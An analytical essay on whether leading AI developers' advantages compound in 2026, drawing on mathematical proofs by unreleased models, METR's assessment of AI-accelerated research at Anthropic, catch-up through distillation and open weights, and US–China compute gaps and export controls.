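A proof of an old open problem has advantages over a benchmark score. The answer cannot have been in the training data, and a computer can check it. A proof can also show what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it, which a ranking of released models cannot. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other problems.

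But companies choose which problems to attack and report mainly their successes. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI said each solution had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A developer that solves 10 of 1,000 problems can make the same announcement as one that solves 10 of 20. OpenAI improved on this in October by publishing statistics on the problems it had attempted.

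Challenges set by outsiders avoid much of this bias. In February OpenAI tried the ten research problems of First Proof, a test written by mathematicians, and thought at least five of its answers were probably right (OpenAI). It had also been confident about a sixth, which turned out to be wrong. The science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation about colliding particles that he expected to need enormous amounts of computation, and Claude did it within a month (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026). Such tests are rare, however, and companies don't have to disclose failed attempts.

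Companies also choose when to announce results. Alpöge had his proof on 16 November but released it on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect" and that he had discussed it with Anthropic's leadership. Anyone comparing developers on 19 November would have missed the most important result.

Anthropic and OpenAI were probably close in mathematics by late November. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas are hard to compute, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's result is slightly stronger. Either OpenAI already had a proof and hurried to publish it, or its model found one within hours of learning that a proof existed. In either case, its model must have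 been close to Anthropic's.

Mathematical results have not predicted the ranking of released models very well. October's results suggested that OpenAI was ahead, yet Anthropic released the best model on 9 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index a month before Google posted its six papers. OpenAI had by far the most published proofs, but its GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse than Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own office tasks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that skill at proofs does not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding.

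The proofs are good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have strong unreleased models. They are weaker evidence of how the three rank, and almost no evidence about Meta or xAI, which may not have spent much effort on famous conjectures.

Many mathematicians object to treating these problems as a contest. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that using famous problems as a benchmark harms their field. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Proving a conjecture used to be a good proxy because people had to develop new ideas that others could then use.

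The Riemann proof supports their argument. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge himself had not mastered large parts of the reasoning when he released it. The quasi-Riemann proof is a partial counterexample, since number theorists had worked out its main ideas within two weeks and found that it combined known methods in a surprising way. The objection matters less to the question of who leads, because a proof that nobody understands still shows what a model can do, though it may do little for anyone else's research.

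### Whether talent decides

It is hard to test whether talent decides the race, because good researchers and large amounts of compute tend to be in the same places. Greenblatt's formula combining research labour and R&D compute offers a rough way to separate their effects. A developer with half its rival's research compute would need 76% more research labour, through more people or better ones, to progress at the same speed. Anthropic could have offset OpenAI's roughly 22% advantage in research compute at the end of 2025 with 18% more labour. A moderate advantage in talent could therefore decide the order among the top three, but it could hardly make up for having a tenth of a rival's chips.

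The formula treats skill and headcount as interchangeable, which may understate the value of the best researchers. One person who abandons a bad idea early can free thousands of chips for months. But even brilliant researchers depend on their employer's tools. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. A researcher who moved to a company with a much smaller budget would lose much of that help.

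The mathematical results suggest that both skill and access to models matter. Excellent number theorists had been unable to get beyond the case ℓ = 3 for 55 years, and ℓ = 5 was solved soon after one of them could use an internal version of Gemini 4. They had evidently lacked access to the model. Skill seems to have mattered more in Alpöge's case, because Claude had already failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis when Anthropic simply asked it to. But the model also improved between August and November, so his guidance may not explain the whole difference.

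When a researcher leaves, the code, data, trained parameters and chips stay behind. The researcher mostly takes judgement about what works and, just as usefully, what doesn't. Benaich (2026) notes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that papers leave out failures and rejected alternatives. A new employer that learns about these from the researcher can skip the experiments that would have revealed them.

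This knowledge loses value quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Barnett reported, a nine-month-old recipe needs about 2.3 times as much compute as the latest one. Roughly nine months passed between Meta's recruitment drive and Muse Spark. The recruits could have helped Meta reach the methods its rivals used in mid-2025, but they would have had to invent any later improvements themselves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had stopped some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. At Barnett's rate, a year-old recipe would need three times as much compute as the latest one. California, where most of the American developers are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements.

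Departures can matter far more when a group leaves together and raises money. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back in 2024. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company that overtook it in 2026. Doing so took more than five years and over $100 billion from investors, so the knowledge the founders brought in 2021 cannot explain much of Anthropic's present position. Their ability to attract and keep other researchers probably explains more.

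## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead grow

A researcher who changes employers leaves the old company's models behind, and those models now do part of the research. If a good model helps its developer build the next one sooner, the developer in front could pull away from everyone else. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Better models speed up AI research.
2. The developer with the best models gains the most speed.
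3. Rivals cannot copy the gain quickly.

If all of this is true, a small lead grows, and money, chips and talent matter mainly because they determine who is ahead when AI starts to automate AI R&D.

### A three-month lead after half a year

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, and the leader's models have just doubled its pace. Over the next six months, the leader makes twelve months of progress at the rival's pace, while the rival makes six. The gap grows from three months to nine. If the rival improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), the gap grows from 3.5 points to 10.5. For comparison, Meta was 7.3 points behind the frontier in August 2026.

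The example keeps the rival at its old speed for all six months, even though it reaches the leader's starting point after three. If models of that quality doubled the leader's pace, they should double the rival's too. Measured at the old pace, the rival would then make three months' progress in the first three months and six months' progress in the next three, and would end up six months behind. At its new pace, it could reach the leader's current level in three months, the same time it would have needed at the start at its old pace.

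This holds for any amount of acceleration, as long as each developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are. The rival then reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. The gap in capability widens as both speed up, but the lead in calendar time stays at three months. For that lead to grow, a given model must speed up the leader's research more than an equally good model later speeds up the rival's.

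### Labour, chips and research speed

Better models clearly help with parts of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. But Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up the development of AI.

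A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. In Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If AI makes the staff four times as productive with the same R&D compute, research goes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If R&D compute also quadruples, research goes four times as fast, because the exponents add up to 1. Doubling the speed through labour alone takes a 3.5-fold gain in productivity.

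"Four times as productive" is a demanding standard. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the Redwood Research post behind the formula, it means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed. The post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

Writing code is only part of AI research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not sped up the other half, eight times the code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Research would then go about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's own estimate of the productivity gain is lower, about 2.5 times, because AI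 writes longer code for the same job and leads people to produce code they hardly need. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

A rival with weaker models could also keep up by having more chips. Suppose the leader's models make its staff four times as productive and the rival's make its staff three times as productive. By the formula, the rival would match the leader's speed with 42% more R&D compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had perhaps 22% more than Anthropic, which would have made up for about half of such a disadvantage.

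### When the leader sells its models

When a developer sells its best model, its rivals may get part of the speed-up too, unless it stops them from using the model for research. Suppose the leader's internal model makes its staff 3.5 times as productive, which doubles its speed. Suppose also that the version on sale is slightly weaker and makes the rival's staff 2.5 times as productive, so the rival moves at 1.66 times the old speed. The table compares this with the earlier cases, where the leader always starts three months ahead and moves at double speed.

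| The rival | Gap after six months, at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| never speeds up | 9 months | 9 months |
| doubles its speed once its own models are good enough | 6 months | 3 months |
| uses the leader's released models from the start | 5.1 months | 3.1 months |

The leader's private advantage is the gap between its internal model and the best model its rivals can build or buy. This gap can be large. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

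The leader could stop selling its best models, but those sales help pay for its chips. If stopping sales halved its R&D compute, its research would slow by 27% according to the formula. Customers would also take their money to rivals, who could spend it on chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI has sped up a frontier developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team did not ask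 to try Anthropic's unreleased models and relied on records of their performance.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR's published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with almost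 no acceleration.

The result also depends on internal models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

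When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, in which case 1.4 would be the better estimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including them distorts the comparison, which would favour 1.9. METR did not settle on either explanation.

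Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes rivals could copy some of its gains by learning how it made them, and that belief is evidence against the third premise.

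METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it studies, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. But Anthropic had not been exaggerating its speed in public. In August it published a report saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described a higher true figure as plausible.

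In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for overall progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met this second threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

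### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the 1.9 estimate is right, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now they try far more ideas.

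If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and the speed-up has to come from methods. If methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, it would be 3.5 to 7.4 times.

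Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one then takes more work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That figure is similar to Cotra's, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so they give her estimate little support.

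New ideas get harder to find, which also makes it more difficult for a lead to compound. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to add more and more labour just to keep progress at twice the old rate. Cotra expects AI to do this, and thinks the gains could compound extremely fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

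Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but R&D compute also includes the chips that researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a good reason to give them more chips. If AI raises productivity and the company raises R&D compute by the same factor, then under the formula 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI gives AI 44% and R&D compute 36%, and leaves 20% for everything else.

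This split assumes that Anthropic could expand R&D compute as fast as its researchers' productivity rose, but in 2026 it was short of chips and paying extra for short-term capacity. If productivity rose tenfold and R&D compute only doubled, labour would account for 80% of their joint effect, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64%.

Growth in compute can also explain a speed-up only if compute grew faster than before. Anthropic's compute spending grew roughly fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025 and is on course to grow at about the same rate in 2026, which counts against Tadepalli's estimate. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's stock of chips grew nearly sixfold during 2025. AI's share of the speed-up could reasonably be anywhere from Tadepalli's 44% to METR's 80%.

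The more the speed-up depends on matching compute, the better chance a rich competitor with slightly worse models has of taking the lead. It can buy chips, but it can't buy an internal model that Anthropic refuses to sell.

### A speed-up that OpenAI may have had first

Anthropic may instead be getting a benefit that OpenAI got earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company sped up once, and Anthropic could catch up without any compounding.

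Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the acceleration in AI capabilities seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models, but that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

This explanation would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 if the data from all developers already included OpenAI's earlier speed-up. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. But it does not explain why METR, after seeing the private evidence, thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Both explanations could be partly right if reasoning training started the acceleration and AI doing research sustained it.

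The growth rate of companies' combined revenue can rise even when no single company's does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total. Similarly, the best ECI scores can start rising faster when a developer that was already improving quickly takes the lead.

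### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which it attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

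Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a quite different account a few weeks later. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains. Google had released more models by then, so the situation may have changed. But more frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index the company tracked over time.

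Google may have gained less from AI than Anthropic because its models were weaker at the time, which would support the premise that the best models bring the largest speed-up. Yet Google narrowed its gap to the frontier from 5.4 points in mid-August to about three in October. If the leader had been improving at 28 points a year and Google at 14, the gap would have widened by more than two points in those two months. Google had found no significant speed-up from AI, and apparently caught up by using more compute and organising its work better.

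### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026, covers 13 base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated that the pace of improvement in 2026 was seven times the old pace. At that rate, ten months would bring as much improvement as nearly six years at the old pace. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

The result shows that the pace changed but not why. If Mowshowitz is right that pretraining added almost nothing to OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, the sevenfold figure compares 2026 with an unusually poor period. OpenAI may also have kept training some of its existing networks instead of starting new ones, in which case some of the 13 models would be later versions of the same network. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page about Anthropic's loss figures, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic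 both probably do this.

OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. The company therefore seems to expect AI's largest effect on pretraining to come after 2026, although AI may well have contributed to that year's new methods.

Whatever the cause, OpenAI's pretraining sped up in the same year that METR found Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR measured the two companies differently, so its results don't establish which sped up more, but they make it unlikely that only Anthropic did. If both sped up at about the same time, the frontier would advance faster without either company gaining a larger lead.

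### What would show that a lead is compounding

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so even an accurately measured doubling would not prove that Anthropic's lead was growing. A better test is how long each rival takes to reach a score after the leader first reaches it. If rivals needed three months to match one model, five to match the next and eight to match the one after that, the leader's lead in time would be growing. If the delay stayed at three months while scores rose faster and faster, AI would be accelerating research without lengthening the lead.

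A growing delay could still come from money or chips. It would show that AI-driven research was responsible only if the leader pulled ahead of a rival with about as much R&D compute and kept speeding up as its models improved. A one-time doubling of the leader's pace, like the one nostalgebraist describes, adds the same amount to the gap each month for as long as the rival stays slower.

Errors in the scores would hide a widening lead at first. Suppose a rival improves by 14 points a year and the leader improves 1.9 times as fast, by 27. The gap widens by about one point a month. If each score could be off by three points either way, and the errors are independent, the measured gap could be off by about four points, so the widening would take about four months to stand out. If the rival had sped up to 21 points a year, it would take about nine months.

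So far, the ranking of released models shows little sign that a lead compounds. OpenAI was 5.6 points ahead of Anthropic in August 2025, just before AI began to make a large difference to research, but a year later Anthropic was 0.8 points ahead. If the leader gained the most from its models, OpenAI's lead should have grown. AI may not have been useful enough in 2025 for that lead to matter, so the period since August 2026 is a better test. OpenAI regained the lead in the autumn with GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic took it back with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI roughly matched that model about a week later.

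A gap between companies' unreleased models could still be growing without the public being able to see it. To measure it, an evaluator would need each company's scores on the same tests and the dates when staff first had access to each model. METR used such dates for Anthropic's models, but comparing the companies would also require dates from OpenAI and Google.

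## How fast rivals catch up

A lead can compound only if rivals are slow to copy what the leader does, and so far they have been fairly quick. They can draw on published methods, open-weight models and distillation. They also benefit from the falling cost of reaching a given level of capability and from knowing that it can be reached.

### How capability spreads

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it explained the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model. Investors worried that cheaper training would hurt the American leaders, and American technology stocks briefly lost over a trillion dollars, according to Stanford HAI. The leaders keep most of their methods private, though, so a rival that relies on papers tends to learn them late or not at all.

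A newcomer can download an open-weight model instead of training its own. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $13 million at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. Anyone who downloads the model saves that cost and the cost of the experiments behind it. But the developers of the most capable models keep their weights private, so a download brings a newcomer only to the level of the best open-weight model.

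Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring a follower closer to the leading models. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This skips much of the trial and error that went into training the stronger model, and it costs little. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported prices that put Claude Opus 5.5 at about $20 per million output tokens, so ten billion tokens would cost $200,000. Getting access is harder, because American developers forbid this use of their models and can close the accounts of anyone they catch.

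American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts told Fortune this was not the only explanation for China's progress. Even if the accusation is true, it does not show how many months the companies saved. A successful crackdown would be a better test, because the Chinese lag should then grow.

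The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls quickly. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) three months later with about an eighth of the compute. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher less than seven months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, but that comparison exaggerates the trend, since xAI used its chips inefficiently and Epoch AI calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative.

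An eightfold reduction in compute in three months is still far more than the threefold a year that Barnett cited. Part of it probably reflects differences between the companies rather than progress over time. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could also account for some of it, because the trained model's compute figure leaves out what the stronger model's developer used to produce those answers.

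Knowing that something is possible helps rivals catch up, but its effect is the hardest to measure. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them, and DeepSeek had a strong one four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but OpenAI's success showed that it was worth a large budget. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November 2026, may be an example of a rival catching up faster. A rival that knows a result is possible knows where to search but not which of many possible methods works, so the knowledge helps most when the rival has the chips to try them.

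### Measured lags of four and seven months

Open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap widened slightly.

A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data ending around the start of 2026, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Every model at the frontier of the index over that period was American. The lag ranged from four months to 14, with the longest running from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model first surpassed it in May 2024.

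Chinese developers largely set the open-weight frontier. Kimi K2.5 and its successor K2.6, both Chinese, were among the strongest open-weight models of early 2026. These two averages differ because they cover different years and use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another, so they don't show that Chinese developers are three months behind the open-weight frontier.

Individual cases from Epoch AI's later data suggest that the longer figure still applied in 2026. Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3 came out. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 that April, a little over eight months after its release. These gaps are counted from the American model's release, while Epoch AI's averages are shorter because they count from the last day the American frontier was still at that level.

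### An eight-point gap and a four-month lag

An 8-point gap on the ECI should equal more than four months. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year over the long run, and at that rate 8 points should take 6.9 months. At 15 points a year, it should take 6.4 months. For 8 points to equal four months, the best score would have to rise by 24 points a year.

The difference comes mostly from a generous definition of a match. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of its benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Eight points in six months is 16 points a year, close to the long-run trend.

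The measured lag depends heavily on the rule, as Kimi K2.6 shows. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. The frontier passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was five months behind by the strict rule. If the generous rule counts K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.2 and led until 5 February 2026, the lag falls to about two and a half months.

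Six months is the more useful figure for estimating when an open-weight model will match today's best model. Epoch AI acknowledges that even six months may be too short, because its index probably overrates open-weight models and leaves out closed models that outsiders cannot test.

### Why Stanford found almost no gap

Stanford HAI reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from ratings based on user votes on Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

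A percentage means little on this scale because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the same lead would shrink to 1.6% without any votes changing. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The lead also looks larger when measured in time. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point lead is roughly five months of progress. The 2.7% lead in Stanford's data therefore implies a lag close to Epoch AI's figure of seven months.

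Two models can look close on Arena but far apart on ECI. Claude Opus 4.6 was 49 Arena points ahead of GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so people would prefer its answer 57% of the time. On ECI it was 8.7 points ahead, which is over seven months of progress at the usual rate. Many questions people ask on Arena are easy enough for both models to answer well, while the hardest benchmarks separate them.

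Both measures have faults. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting models to the site. It also cites a review of common benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%, depending on the test. But the two scales measure different things. Someone who wants help with an email may hardly notice a seven-month lag, but someone who wants an agent to work on a large program for hours probably will.

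### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the lag in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro made the gap look very small for a few weeks. Willison reported that when it appeared on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Kimi also cost half as much as Opus. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights, which anyone can now download.

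The new model has the same base as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Moonshot says it improved the model mainly by using much more compute for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If so, Moonshot did more than copy another model's answers, though a developer can distil a stronger model before using reinforcement learning.

Fable 5.2 scored 65 on 9 November, so Kimi's distance from the top score grew from 3 points to 10 in 17 days. Neither figure is a good measure of the lag by itself, because the first dates from just before a big American release and the second from just after it.

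Kimi K3 was much further behind on a demanding cybersecurity test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results of testing by British and American government institutes in July. In 41 tasks based on real software flaws, K3 never became able to run any code it chose on the target, while the best closed models did in about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results.

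Hacking may also be an area where Chinese developers are unusually weak or have tried less hard. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights, so later tests of that skill will be a poor measure of the model's general ability.

Analysts' estimates for November are higher than Epoch AI's four months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Most of this evidence fits a lag of about six months or slightly more. Kimi's October score could be an early sign that the lag is shrinking, or just a good result on a favourable set of tests.

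### The American advantage in compute

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated how much new computing power the United States and China would each get in 2026 under different American export policies. If the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, it would get 31 times as much as China. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, it would get less than four times as much. The institute later estimated that the five largest American developers would average about ten times the compute of their Chinese counterparts at the end of 2026.

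Estimates for whole countries are similar. Wang gives America about seven times China's computing capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives it about nine times. But an individual American company's lead could be much smaller if China pooled its chips, a possibility Parrack considers. At a nine-to-one ratio, five American developers that shared all of America's compute equally would each have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. Since the five use only part of America's compute, that project could come close to matching one of them.

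China cannot yet replace American chips with its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, figures it describes as very generous. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster.

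The China analyst Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that limited capital, as well as chip controls, holds back Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan testified, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, roughly four and a half times Alibaba's planned yearly average. Lifting the chip controls would therefore narrow the compute gap but probably not close it.

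### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though its policy has changed direction several times. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, because the rules mainly covered where the chips went, not who used them over the internet.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies headquartered in China from getting remote access to restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to such companies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia,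 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American, because chips sold there might end up serving China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or several linked ones. At a quarter of their peak speed, that many H100s would need almost a year to train a model like Kimi K2.5.

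A Chinese developer could rent fewer chips than that at each of many separate sites. That would be enough for many experiments, since Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods he studied on eight H100s. Splitting chips across sites would work badly for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule is too new to have affected any model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Enforcement has also been weak. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the government took months to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

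Rhodium Group also estimated how American policy could change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In its stricter one, America blocks remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws Nvidia's licences to sell its H200 chip to China.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows strongly | 2030, if it grows weakly |
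|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

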